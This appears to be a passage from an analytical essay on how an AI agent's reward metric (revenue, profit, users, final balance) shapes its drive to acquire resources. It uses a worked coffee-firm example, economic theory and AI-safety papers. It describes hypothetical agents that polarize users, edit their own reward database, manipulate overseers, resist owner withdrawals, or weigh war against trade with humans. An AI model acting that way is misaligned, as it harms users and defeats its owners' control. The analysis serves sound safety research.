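Soares later took a firmer position in a 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, relies mainly on the claims that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. The first claim implies that an AI would have little to gain from trading with people, and the second implies that Δ is close to zero. Both are claims about future AI that don't follow from the theorems.

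Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the same comparison between trade and force but expect trade to last much longer. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40%. Continued trade would make peace worth still more. They agree that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. But they argue that such an AI would have to be able to win with almost no losses or risk, and so quickly that people couldn't destroy their own property first.

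Salib and Goldstein also consider what happens when both sides are choosing, which the one-agent model leaves out. In their model of present law, people and AIs each get 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if neither attacked than if both did. Salib and Goldstein argue that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue would raise the value of long-run trade enough to make cooperation stable as well as mutual attack, though each side would cooperate only if it expected the other to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can include a supplier's reaction only by assuming that the agent can predict how the supplier's region will respond to each action.

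## Revenue, profit and user counts compared in one firm

When apples are free, a revenue maximizer and a profit maximizer have the same reason to pick them. Their plans differ once they have to pay for inputs, and we can calculate by how much if we know their objectives.

A hypothetical firm sells coffee by subscription in an office building. It starts with $100 in cash and buys k sacks of beans at $8 each, which it pays for at the end of the period. It sells all k sacks for 20 − k dollars each, so its revenue is 20k − k². Each sack brings in two users, until all 30 people in the building are users.

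| Sacks | Revenue | Profit | Users | Closing cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 27 | 6 | 127 |
| 6 | 84 | 36 | 12 | 136 |
| 8 | 96 | 32 | 16 | 132 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 12 | 96 | 0 | 24 | 100 |
| 15 | 75 | −45 | 30 | 55 |

An agent rewarded on profit buys 6 sacks. The sixth adds $9 to revenue, but a seventh would add only $7, less than its $8 cost. An agent rewarded on revenue buys 10 sacks, the last of which adds $1. An eleventh would reduce revenue, because the lower price needed to sell it would apply to every sack. An agent rewarded on users buys 15 sacks and sells them at $5 each, $3 below cost. It would do equally well with 16 sacks, or with 17, which is the most the firm can pay for, because the user count would stay at 30.

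If the supplier demanded payment in advance, $100 would buy only 12 sacks, so the user maximizer would have to stop at 24 users. It would still buy more sacks than the other two.

### The most inputs and the least cash

The user maximizer uses the most inputs, 15 sacks, while the revenue maximizer uses 10 and the profit maximizer uses 6. The order reverses for final wealth, with the profit maximizer holding $136, the revenue maximizer $120 and the user maximizer $55.

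Which objective makes an agent acquire the most depends on whether we count sacks of coffee or cash. The sacks measure how much of the world's coffee the agent will take, and the cash measures what it could buy next. Both are resources in the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and the theorems provide no way to weigh one against the other.

The profit maximizer ends up wealthiest almost by definition, since closing wealth is opening wealth plus profit. This holds even when the input lasts. Suppose the firm bought machines instead of beans and could resell them at the end for the full $8 each. Buying 10 would leave it with $120 in cash and $80 in machines, more in total than buying any other number. Machines that lost no value wouldn't count as an expense, so profit would equal revenue and the profit maximizer would buy 10 as well.

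### A revenue maximizer never buys less

The order of the revenue and profit maximizers by inputs is no accident of these numbers. Let R(k) be the revenue from k units of an input and w its price. Let a be a quantity that maximizes profit and b a quantity that maximizes revenue. Then

R(b) ≥ R(a), because b maximizes revenue, and

R(a) − wa ≥ R(b) − wb, because a maximizes profit.

Rearranging the second line and then using the first gives

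w(b − a) ≥ R(b) − R(a) ≥ 0.

Since w is positive, b is at least as large as a. The proof requires both agents to have the same options and pay the same positive price, but it holds for a revenue curve of any shape.

The two agents can buy the same amount. If the supplier had only 5 sacks, both would buy all 5. If the beans were free, profit would equal revenue and both would buy 10, as in the orchard. The difference between their purchases grows as the price rises. The profit maximizer buys 10 − w/2 sacks, which is 9 at a price of $2, 6 at $8 and none at $20. The revenue maximizer buys 10 at any of these prices, although at $20 it ends the period with no cash.

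With several inputs, the same argument shows only that the revenue maximizer spends at least as much in total as the profit maximizer. It may use less of a particular input. Suppose a shop can spend $30 on three assistants and bring in $60 of revenue, or spend $50 on one assistant and a rented machine and bring in $70. The profit maximizer hires the three assistants, because that makes a profit of $30 rather than $20. The revenue maximizer hires one assistant and rents the machine, so it spends more but employs fewer people.

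### User counts have no fixed place

No similar proof ranks the user maximizer against the revenue and profit maximizers, because the number of users needn't follow revenue or cost. Its rank depends on how many units it takes to reach the maximum number of users.

| Users per sack | Sacks needed for 30 users | Place by inputs used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | Above revenue |
| 4 | 8 | Between profit and revenue |
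| 10 | 3 | Below profit |

At 10 users per sack, 3 sacks are enough. An agent that stops there uses the fewest inputs of the three agents but ends with $127 in cash, more than the revenue maximizer's $120 and less than the profit maximizer's $136. The ranking by inputs is therefore no longer the reverse of the ranking by cash.

However, the user count gives the agent no reason to stop at 3 sacks, since any number from 3 to 17 gives it 30 users. It may take more than it needs, like the apple seller with its spare crates. Without a ceiling, the agent would buy 17 sacks at either rate, because money matters to it only as a limit on what it can buy.

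### Baumol's minimum profit

Few owners would let an agent pursue revenue regardless of profit. In 1958 the economist William Baumol described managers of large companies in oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers, as maximizing revenue as long as profit stays above some acceptable minimum. In *On the Theory of Oligopoly* (Baumol, 1972), a reprint of the 1958 paper, he disclaimed any generality for the model and said that it fitted his "own rather spotty observation" of American firms.

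If the coffee firm's owner requires a profit of at least $32, the agent can buy between 4 and 8 sacks. It buys 8, for a revenue of $96. A minimum of $36 would force it to act as a profit maximizer, and any minimum of $20 or less would let it buy 10. The comparison proof still works, because the profit maximizer's choice meets any minimum the firm can meet.

*A Generalized Theory of the Firm* (Brown and Revankar, 1971) drops the fixed minimum and models a firm that values both revenue and profit. If the coffee firm's agent values a dollar of revenue and a dollar of profit equally, it again buys 8 sacks. The supplier then receives $64, up from $48 under profit maximization, and the owner's profit falls from $36 to $32.

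Baumol assumed that more advertising always brings in more revenue, so a revenue maximizer spends any profit above the minimum on advertising. An earlier version of the model by R. L. Sandmeyer had in effect treated the cost of producing more as zero. *The Revenue Maximization Oligopoly Model* (Haveman and De Bartolo, 1968) showed that when producing more costs money, the firm produces less, charges more and advertises more than in Sandmeyer's version.

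The coffee firm can do the same. Suppose the minimum profit is $10 and each dollar of advertising adds 50 cents to revenue. With 10 sacks, the agent can spend $20 on advertising and bring in $110 of revenue. If it cuts back to 8 sacks, it can spend $44 on advertising and bring in $118. A profit maximizer would never buy this advertising, because it returns only half its cost. The revenue maximizer spends $108 in total and the profit maximizer spends $48. Advertising accounts for $44 of the $60 difference.

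A revenue maximizer can also appear to have less market power than it does. Economists often measure market power by the Lerner index, the share of the price that exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. With the same customers and supplier, the coffee firm's index is 0.43 under profit maximization, 0.20 under revenue maximization and −0.60 for the agent that sells at a loss to gain users. *The Lerner index and revenue maximization* shows that when firms maximize revenue subject to a minimum profit, a positive index still indicates market power, but its size no longer measures how much. Without further information, we can't tell from a zero or negative index whether a firm has market power.

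### Did managers really prefer sales?

Baumol developed his hypothesis partly in an exchange of letters with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* (Chirat, 2020) reconstructs that exchange from Galbraith's archive. Baumol had two kinds of reason for putting sales first. The first was that falling sales reduce a firm's market power and discourage customers, retailers and lenders. The second was that managers, who control large companies without owning them, gain more from growth in the company's size than from growth in its profit, both in pay and in the range of activities they control.

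Galbraith agreed that businessmen care about sales but found a contradiction in Baumol's draft, which used sales to explain prices, then switched to profit for investment. He called this a "skillful but altogether too flexible adjustment" of assumptions to arguments. Baumol conceded that sales and profits couldn't each be more important than the other, and offered the minimum-profit rule as the best approximation he could find. In a 1962 version about growth over time, profit became a means of financing more sales, which makes it an instrumental goal in the sense used here.

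Much of the later evidence concerned managers' pay. *Contracts and the Market for Executives* (Rosen, 1990) reported similar estimates across periods and countries, with a firm that is 10% larger paying its top executives about 2.5% more. Rosen didn't think this showed whether firms maximize sales or profit, although it seems to support Baumol. Even if every firm maximized profit, large firms might pay more because they hire abler executives, whose decisions affect more people. Large firms also tend to have large profits, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and profit on pay.

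Rosen also reported that executive pay rises roughly in proportion to the accounting rate of return. If both figures applied to the coffee firm's manager, going from 6 sacks to 10 would raise the manager's pay by less than 5% through higher sales and cut it by about 44% through the lower return. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from different studies, but it suggests that pay can rise with firm size without giving managers a reason to sacrifice profit.

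Other studies have conflicting results. *Executive Compensation and Firm Size* lists several that support Baumol's view of pay and size, but also Lewellen and Huntsman's 1970 study, which found that profit mattered most. Sharma and Smith (2001) found that revenue growth, rather than profit growth, was among the main determinants of executive pay in Australia and Canada.

The dispute about managers' motives matters less for an AI agent, because the owner chooses its reward. But the owner has to specify any minimum profit, because an agent rewarded on revenue alone won't maintain one unless low profit would reduce its sales.

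### When a rival is watching

The profit maximizer ends up wealthiest when the agents run the same firm in the same circumstances, but it may not when they run competing firms. In *Sales or Profits?*, Brady (2025) modeled two firms that sell the same product and so receive the same price. Each firm first chooses whether to maximize revenue or profit, then chooses how much to produce.

With equal costs, a revenue maximizer makes more profit than a profit-maximizing rival whenever both produce something. The margin on each unit is the same for both firms, and the revenue maximizer sells more units. Its rival produces less because it expects the market to be full. Applying Brady's formulas to the coffee firm's customers gives these profits:

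| Cost per sack | Both maximize profit | One of each | Both maximize revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 16 each | Revenue maximizer 12.4, profit maximizer 1.8 | −8.9 each |
| $4 | 28.4 each | Revenue maximizer 32, profit maximizer 16 | 17.8 each |

At $8, an owner who wants profit should still choose a profit maximizer, because beating the rival isn't worth the fall in price. At $4, a revenue maximizer earns its owner more whichever kind of agent the rival has, so both owners choose one and each earns 17.8 instead of 28.4.

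An owner who cares only about wealth may therefore have a reason to reward revenue. The argument depends on the rival expecting the higher output and cutting back. If the rival doesn't know the agent's goal, or doesn't believe the owner will stick to it, the advantage may not appear.

### Users as a means to revenue

The coffee firm's revenue and profit maximizers value users only as a source of money. If such an agent can change what people want, or whether they can buy from someone else, it may have a reason to do so.

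*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to look for such reasons using a causal influence diagram, a graph of one decision problem. The graph has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility and other nodes for relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. The single decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process, so the method can cover an agent that acts many times.

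One example is a system that recommends posts and whose utility is the number of clicks. Its choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to make the user more polarized and so easier to predict.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X matters to its utility. To test for this, compare two situations. In the first, the agent follows an optimal policy. In the second, everything the agent does stays the same, except that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. In symbols, with o for what the agent observes, there is an incentive if

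E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for every optimal policy. U is the agent's utility and U(X_d) is its utility in the second situation.

Some invented click rates show how this works. Suppose that heated posts polarize the user and calm posts don't.

| | User not polarized | User polarized |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 30% | 20% |
| Heated posts | 25% | 50% |

The optimal policy is to show heated posts, which polarize the user and get clicks 50% of the time. The same posts would get clicks only 25% of the time if the user had the opinions that calm posts produce, so the system benefits from changing the user's opinions. If heated posts got clicks 50% of the time from both kinds of user, the system would still show them and polarize people, but the polarization would be a side effect, with no instrumental control incentive.

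### A test that needs only the arrows

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the two expected values are equal and there is no incentive. For any diagram with such a path, they showed how to choose numbers so that the incentive exists.

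"Admits" therefore means that the incentive is possible given the arrows. If there is a path, whether the incentive is present depends on the numbers, but no numbers can produce it without one.

The test also separates what an agent would benefit from controlling from what it can control. A recommender might do better if users' original opinions had been different, so those opinions have what Everitt and colleagues call value of control. But the recommender can't change them retroactively, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), a forerunner of the paper, introduced a similar distinction because an earlier definition counted events the agent couldn't bring about and so overstated its incentives.

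This method starts from one fixed objective, unlike the count over permutations. We can draw a diagram for each of the coffee firm's metrics and look for paths in each one.

| What the agent might change | Revenue | Profit | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people like coffee | Path | Path | Path |
| A rival's access to the building | Path | Path | Path, unless people would join both firms |
| The supplier's price | Path only if cash limits purchases | Path | Path only if cash limits purchases |

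The metrics differ most in the last row. Suppose the supplier wants payment in advance and the agent can bargain. Cutting the supplier's price from $8 to $6 would raise the highest possible profit from $36 to $49 and let the user maximizer buy enough sacks to reach all 30 people instead of 24. It would not increase the revenue maximizer's revenue, because that agent can already afford the 10 sacks that maximize it.

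If the reward comes from a sales database that the agent can edit, the agent's decisions can also affect its reward through that database, whichever of the three metrics the owner has chosen. Everitt and colleagues connect this kind of influence to the worry that an advanced AI system might manipulate its own objective or its overseer.

### What the arrows leave out

All three metrics have a path through the number of sacks, but the agents buy 6, 10 and 15 sacks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of incentives. They add that using the diagrams requires knowing the causal relationships first, and that the diagrams are hard to use for relationships that change over time.

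The more basic reason costs are missing is that the definition includes only effects that pass through X. Suppose the agent can run an $8 campaign that makes people willing to pay $1 more for every sack.

The revenue maximizer runs the campaign because its revenue rises from $100 to $110. The profit maximizer doesn't, because its best profit would fall from $36 to $34. It still meets the definition of having an instrumental control incentive on people's tastes, because at the 6 sacks it buys, a stronger taste for coffee would bring in another $6 if the change cost nothing. If the campaign cost $5, the profit maximizer would run it, because its profit would rise to $37. Once all 30 people have joined, the user maximizer gains nothing from the campaign, even if it is free.

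Keeping out a rival works in a similar way. Suppose a profit-maximizing competitor sells in the same building at the same costs, and our agent could pay the landlord for exclusive access. If the agent is rewarded on profit, exclusivity raises its profit from $16 to $36, so it will pay up to $20. If it is rewarded on revenue, exclusivity raises its revenue only from about $87 to $100. But the payment doesn't reduce revenue, so the agent would pay up to $120, everything it would have left after paying for its beans. If it were required to make at least $10 in profit, it could pay no more than $26.

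In this firm, the revenue maximizer will therefore pay more than the profit maximizer both to change what people want and to shut out competition, although the profit maximizer could take all the same actions.

### Recommenders and the preferences of their users

A commercial recommender can change its users' preferences only if they respond to what it shows them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely, and describes unwanted changes in preferences as one result. The paper studies users who resist by ignoring some recommendations. Such users weaken the arrow from posts to opinions in the diagram without changing the system's objective.

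Ordinary reward-based learning can find and use that arrow, at least in a simulation where users can be polarized. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes such a simulation by Evans and colleagues, who call the behavior user tampering. They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The algorithm learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations so that later ones catering to that polarization would succeed more consistently. The simulation doesn't establish how easily real users polarize, or whether a deployed system has a long enough horizon to benefit.

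Evidence from a working platform shows a less direct effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a temporary campaign that the platform ran to promote a social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and changed what it showed them. The platform became more engaging and stayed that way after the campaign ended. Users started the change in behaviour and the recommender sustained it, so the experiment doesn't show a recommender altering preferences to collect more reward later.

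Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. In the invented example, the model predicts 30% for calm posts and 25% for heated ones, so the system shows calm posts. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts. A model trained on people who had already read a series of heated posts might predict 50% for heated posts and bring the problem back. One remedy is to train the model on posts offered one at a time.

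The diagram doesn't show the redesign's commercial cost. Actual clicks fall from 50% to 30%, so a company that earns money from each click loses two-fifths of that income. Its owner may care about polarization, but someone judging the redesign only by revenue would have no reason to accept the loss.

Companies change these metrics for commercial and technical reasons. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that around 2011–2012 YouTube replaced click-through rate with watch time and session length as its main targets. At the time, YouTube was trying to make advertising viable at scale, and the field was coming to rely on behaviour as evidence of what people prefer. A misleading title that gets a click but loses the viewer after ten seconds is worth much less under watch time. But viewers' preferences affect both what they click and how long they watch, so an agent could still raise the metric by changing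 those preferences.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that the problem is relying on behaviour at all, because what people do is poor evidence of what they want to want. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that we can't infer a person's preferences from choices alone and need other sources, such as introspection and discussion. A count of daily users has this weakness because it includes both people who enjoy opening an app every evening and people who do so while wishing to quit, without distinguishing between them.

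## How time horizon and final balances change the incentive

If an owner changes only when a metric is counted, an agent that would have bought equipment may keep its cash instead. The metric itself stays the same, unlike when YouTube switched its recommender from clicks to watch time.

The coffee firm's beans paid off within a single period, so timing didn't matter. Suppose instead that a firm has $100 in cash and can spend all of it on a machine that brings in $25 a year, starting the year after purchase. The machine has no resale value. It also has no running costs, so the $25 is both revenue and profit. Profit here means cash profit, which counts the machine's full price in the year of purchase.

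### When a purchase pays for itself

For each dollar of the price, the agent spends 1 now and gets r in every later period. The purchase raises the discounted total of profit only if

rγ + rγ² + rγ³ + … = rγ/(1 − γ) > 1,

which rearranges to γ > 1/(1 + r). With r = 0.25, the discount factor must be above 0.8. The launderette's refit cost 30 and added 10 a year, so its r is 1/3 and the formula gives the same threshold of 0.75 as before.

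If a machine costs $100 and returns $25 a year, its yearly return r is 0.25 of its price. For an agent that doesn't discount but whose run ends after n more years, the machine returns rn times its price in total, so buying it is profitable only if n is greater than 1/r. Four years only recover the price, so the agent needs at least five. If the agent discounts and the run has no end date, the weights on the later years must add up to more than 1/r. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the weights 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on add up to exactly 4, so the agent only breaks even. An agent that discounts at 0.9 and also faces an end date needs six years.

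An agent rewarded on revenue doesn't count the $100 as a loss, so it buys the machine if it has one more year to run and gives that year any weight. An agent rewarded on user counts does the same if the machine attracts users. Ekman (1978), in *Some Dynamic Economic Models of the Firm*, remarked that firms with goals other than profit seem to need investment and growth at least as much as profit maximizers do.

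A shortage of cash changes this. Suppose the firm has only the $100, the owner collects the takings every year, and the money could instead buy stock that sells for $150 next year. For the revenue maximizer, buying the machine now means giving up $150 of sales, so it chooses the machine only if 25/(1 − γ) is more than 150, or γ is above about 0.83. A profit maximizer has the same preference between the machine and the stock, because both cost $100. The two agents differ only when γ is below 2/3, where the profit maximizer buys neither and the revenue maximizer still buys the stock.

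Depreciation also changes the threshold. If the accountant spreads the price over the ten years after the purchase, the firm reports a $15 profit from the machine each year. An agent rewarded on reported profit buys it even if it looks only one year ahead. After three years, the firm would have reported $45 of profit from the machine, but its cash would be down $25.

The firm could buy the machine, keep its $100, or pay the $100 to the owner. The table shows the agent's score in dollars under several rules. In the payout rows, the firm pays the machine's earnings to the owner as they arrive.

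| Scoring rule | Buy the machine | Keep the cash | Pay the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash profit this year | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cash profit, this year and the next three | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cash profit, this year and the next ten | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash balance after three more years | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Cash balance after ten more years | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Payouts to the owner, γ = 0.9, no end date | 225 | 0 | 100 |
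| Payouts to the owner, γ = 0.7, no end date | 58 | 0 | 100 |

Hoarding cash is the best strategy only when the agent is scored on its final balance and little time remains. An agent scored on profit over a short term also doesn't buy the machine, but its score is the same whether or not the cash stays in the firm.

### A balance as the goal

A firm's cash at the end of a year is its cash at the start, plus the year's cash profit, minus whatever it pays out. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, use the same rule for a firm's capital. Adding up the years of an episode, which is a run with a fixed start and end, gives

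final balance − starting balance = total cash profit − total payouts.

If there are no payouts and no discounting, an agent rewarded on total cash profit has the same optimal policies as one rewarded on the final balance.

With discounting, an agent rewarded on each year's profit can choose differently from one rewarded only on its final balance. At γ = 0.5, the first agent won't buy the machine even with ten years to go, because the later earnings are worth only $25 to it now. If the only reward is the balance after ten years, discounting multiplies every possible score by the same 0.5¹⁰, so the agent still prefers the $250 it would end with if it bought the machine to the $100 it would have otherwise. Discounting doesn't change an agent's choices when the whole reward arrives at once on a fixed date.

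The two agents also react differently to payouts. Suppose the owner wants to take $50 out of the firm in the fifth year. An agent rewarded on its final balance loses at least $50 of reward, so it has a reason to prevent the withdrawal. An agent rewarded on each year's profit has already received its reward for that money and loses future reward only if it needed the cash for a later purchase. The owner can remove this difference by adding payouts back to the final balance when calculating the reward.

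Loans cause a different problem because they raise the agent's cash balance without any profit. If the agent borrows $500 the day before the count, its balance is $500 higher unless the owner subtracts debts.

An agent rewarded on its final balance values money as an end, not only as a means. The same is true of an agent rewarded on the logarithm of its final wealth, though it takes fewer risks. But both agents value machines and staff only for the cash they bring in.

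### Paying out until the firm fails

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected discounted sum of payments to investors. Their firm has random earnings and fails when its capital reaches zero. Assuming decreasing returns to capital, they show that a profit maximizer keeps all its earnings until its capital reaches a critical level, then pays out everything above that level as fast as it can. The firm is certain to fail in finite time, because a run of losses eventually uses up the capital it has kept.

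A small example shows how this can be optimal. Each year a firm makes $1,000 with probability 0.6 or loses $1,000 with probability 0.4, and it closes for good if its cash runs out. With γ = 0.95, the agent that maximizes discounted payouts keeps at most $3,000. The third $1,000 is worth keeping because it makes bankruptcy less likely, which adds about $1,011 to the expected discounted payouts. Keeping a fourth would add only about $954, so the owner is better off taking that $1,000 now.

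Starting with $3,000, this firm lasts about 21 years on average. If γ is 0.99, the agent keeps up to $9,000. Starting with that amount, the firm lasts about 517 years on average, but it still eventually fails. An agent that starts with $3,000 and never pays anything out has about a 70% chance of surviving forever.

Bankruptcy is a terminal state in this example, and the profit maximizer's optimal policy leads there with certainty. The policy delays payouts to avoid bankruptcy only as long as survival is worth more than the delay costs.

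According to an assessment that Chirat cites, managers in the growth models of Baumol and the economist Robin Marris retain more earnings and pay lower dividends than profit maximizers would. Retained earnings have a larger role in Marris' model because its managers maximize the growth of the firm's capital instead of its sales.

### The last years of an episode

Suppose an episode lasts 12 years and the firm can buy one $100 machine each year. It can now sell any machine for $40, but it then loses that machine's takings for the year.

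An agent rewarded on total cash profit buys machines up to and including year 8. The last of them brings in $75 over the next three years and $40 from its sale in year 12. A machine bought in year 9 would return only $90, so the agent stops investing that year, even though the market has not changed. It sells everything in year 12, when selling a machine brings in $40 and keeping it would bring in only another $25. The agent would also skip repairs and let stocks run out for the same reason.

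Of the three agents, only the profit maximizer liquidates the firm at the end. A revenue maximizer with enough cash keeps buying machines through year 11, because a machine bought that year still adds $25 of revenue in year 12. It doesn't sell its machines at the end, because selling used equipment doesn't count as revenue. An agent rewarded on the number of users in year 12 would spend its remaining cash on free samples.

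An owner can avoid this by making the end unpredictable. If the run has a 5% chance of ending each year, any year could be the last, so the agent has no reason to treat year 12 differently from year 2. It behaves as if it had a discount factor of 0.95.

Another remedy is to count the value of the assets left at the end. *Optimal Operations & Investments of the Firm* models a firm over a fixed interval and adds the discounted value of its final capacity. *Optimal Production, Investment, Advertising, and Price Controls for the Dynamic Monopoly Firm* does the same for a monopoly that also chooses its prices and advertising. If the owner credits the agent with $80 for each machine it still has at the end, the agent will buy one with a single year left, because $25 plus $80 is more than the price. But if the credit is too high, say $110, the agent would buy as many machines as it could on the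 last day just to collect the credit, which would make accumulation a goal in itself again.

In training, a designer often runs many short episodes and resets the firm after each one. If each episode lasts three years, the horizon stays at three years however many episodes the designer runs, because no machine survives a reset. If a machine has no resale value and needs more than three years to earn back its price, the optimal policy for these episodes never buys it, however much it would earn a firm that stayed in business.

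Quarterly targets are different because the machine carries over to the next quarter. An agent that maximizes undiscounted total profit over all quarters buys the machine whenever more than 16 later quarters remain. An agent that cares only about the current quarter's profit never buys one, so the firm could stay small forever even though the agent acts optimally every quarter.

A pass-or-fail target, like the one Bansal and colleagues used for a simulated wholesaler, can also let an agent that cares about later quarters invest in them without lowering its current score. If the target is a profit of $50 and the firm has already made $80, the agent can spend $30 on equipment and still pass. It can also spend freely in a quarter when the target is out of reach.

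### Patience in the theorems

The strongest results of Turner and colleagues are for average reward, and their conjecture about resources is for values of γ close to 1. For an agent rewarded on profit, a machine with annual return r is worth buying when γ is above 1/(1 + r), so at γ = 0.995 even a return of 1% a year is enough. Under average reward, any permanent gain in profit justifies any price the firm can pay, as with the launderette's refit.

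At γ = 0, an optimal policy chooses the next state with the highest reward and ignores everything after it, so a profit maximizer would never buy the machine. Turner and colleagues point out that if γ = 0 and every state's reward comes from the same distribution, two actions that each lead to a single next state are equally likely to be optimal, regardless of how many options follow.

The average-reward results don't fit an episode with a fixed end, because average reward depends on the infinitely distant future, long after the episode is over. Pac-Man with a single "game over" screen has the same problem.

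### The turnpike

Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, a branch of growth economics, among earlier studies of convergent behaviour, citing McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976). Unlike their theorems, turnpike theory deals directly with quantities of resources.

Suppose a bakery makes its own equipment. In a year, one oven and one van together produce four new pieces of equipment, in any mix of ovens and vans, and wear out in the process. An unpaired oven or van produces nothing and doesn't wear out. The bakery starts with one of each and has ten years.

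An agent that wants as many ovens as possible after ten years should make equal numbers of ovens and vans for the first nine. This doubles its stock each year, to 512 pairs, which lets it make 2,048 ovens in the tenth. If it made only ovens in the first year, it would have four ovens and no vans, and could never make another oven. An agent that wants vans should do the same for nine years and then make 2,048 vans. One that wants complete pairs should keep making both, and ends up with 1,024 pairs. The best plans for the three goals differ only in the last year.

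The shared stretch is called the turnpike, an American word for a toll highway. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reproduces the 1958 passage in which Paul Samuelson and two co-authors introduced the comparison. On a long journey the highway is worth taking even if it adds some distance at either end, but the best route for a short trip may not use it at all. If the bakery had only one year, the agent that wanted ovens would make four at once. If the bakery had ten years but started with three ovens and one van, the agent would first make one oven and three vans to restore the balance.

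The bakery's best plans follow the turnpike exactly until the final year. In *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, Tsukui (1966) proved a similarly exact result for an economy of many industries. If each industry has a polyhedral technology, roughly one that combines a finite list of techniques, all efficient paths lie on the same set of growth paths for most of the planning period.

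*Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States* (Radner 1973, first published in 1961) comes closest to a theorem about many goals. It covers a closed economy with constant returns to scale, where only the final state matters. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the path of fastest balanced growth in all but a limited number of periods, and that number doesn't increase with the length of the plan. Radner names the two most restrictive conditions. The preference over final states must be homogeneous, so that doubling every final stock always multiplies the value of the final state by the same factor. Also, no other direction of growth can be as profitable as the balanced path at the model's prices. If two mixes of equipment grew equally fast, agents with different goals could follow different growth paths.

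### Whether the three metrics share a road

The commercial metrics can meet these conditions in the bakery. Suppose that in the last year each pair can make either bread that sells for $400 or free bread that attracts 50 users. With 512 pairs, an agent rewarded on final-year revenue or closing cash gets $204,800, and one rewarded on final users gets 25,600 users. All of these agents build equal numbers of ovens and vans for nine years. In this model, rewarding revenue, profit or user counts leads to the same accumulation of resources because of how the bakery's equipment multiplies.

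The result weakens as the model becomes more like a business. If the town has only 6,000 people, the user maximizer needs 120 pairs. It has them by the end of the seventh year and then has no reason to build more. Its score is no longer homogeneous, since doubling the equipment doesn't double the users.

The agent may also be rewarded on each year's revenue. A pair can make $400 of bread now or become two pairs next year, which could then make $800. The agent waits only if 800γ is more than 400, so γ must be above 0.5, which is the earlier threshold with r = 1. A less patient agent sells its bread at once and never expands. The first turnpike theorems for models with many goods and discounting covered only discount factors close enough to 1.

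Constant returns are the hardest condition for a firm to meet. The bakery can double forever only if its customers' and suppliers' prices stay the same. Dutta and Radner assume decreasing returns partly because constant or increasing returns would make their firm's maximum profit either infinite or zero. But Williamson (1972), in *Profit, Growth and Sales Maximization*, calls the idea of an optimum firm size one of the more discredited in the theory, since the evidence doesn't show costs rising with size in the long run. On the view Williamson describes, a firm is limited by the costs of expansion, which tend to increase with the rate of growth. A large bakery might then be as efficient as a small one and still be unable to double every year.

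In *A Twisted Turnpike*, Keeler (1970) examined how much of turnpike theory still holds when technology changes production possibilities over time.

When growth has a limit, the turnpike is often a steady level at which the firm stays. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a fishery whose manager maximizes the value of the catch minus costs. The water can sustain a fish density of at most 5, but the best steady density is 2.75. If the density starts at 0.5, the manager stops fishing until it reaches 2.75, and if it starts at 4.5, the manager fishes it down to that level. The manager then holds it there until near the end, when he fishes at the maximum rate because fish left in the water add nothing to the score. A longer horizon extends the time spent at 2.75 without raising the level.

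Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise version for linear systems with quadratic costs. At time t in a plan of length T, the distance from the turnpike is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t)),

where ν is a positive number that doesn't depend on T. The constant depends on how far the start and end points are from the turnpike. Both terms are tiny in the middle of a long plan. Cass (1966), in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, proved a turnpike property for an economy that values consumption throughout a finite period, so the reward doesn't have to come at the end.

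These steady-state results allow the starting point and the length of the plan to vary, but they keep the reward collected along the way the same. Changing that reward can move the turnpike. If the coffee firm faced the same customers and supplier every month, had enough cash and carried nothing over, its three agents would keep buying their different one-period amounts, however long the firm ran.

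## Which assumptions fail in a real business

In the coffee firm example so far, the customers and supplier have mostly behaved the same way whatever the agent did. In a real business, customers, suppliers, rivals, courts and lenders react to what the agent does. A theorem that assumes they don't may no longer apply, but we can't infer from that alone how much the agent will acquire, because its reasons for buying may be just as strong, or stronger, when the theorem doesn't apply.

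### Rivals that react

The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities never change. A modeller can build a rival into those probabilities if the rival always follows the same rule, but a rival that learns fits only if the state also records what it has learned. The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a similar limit.

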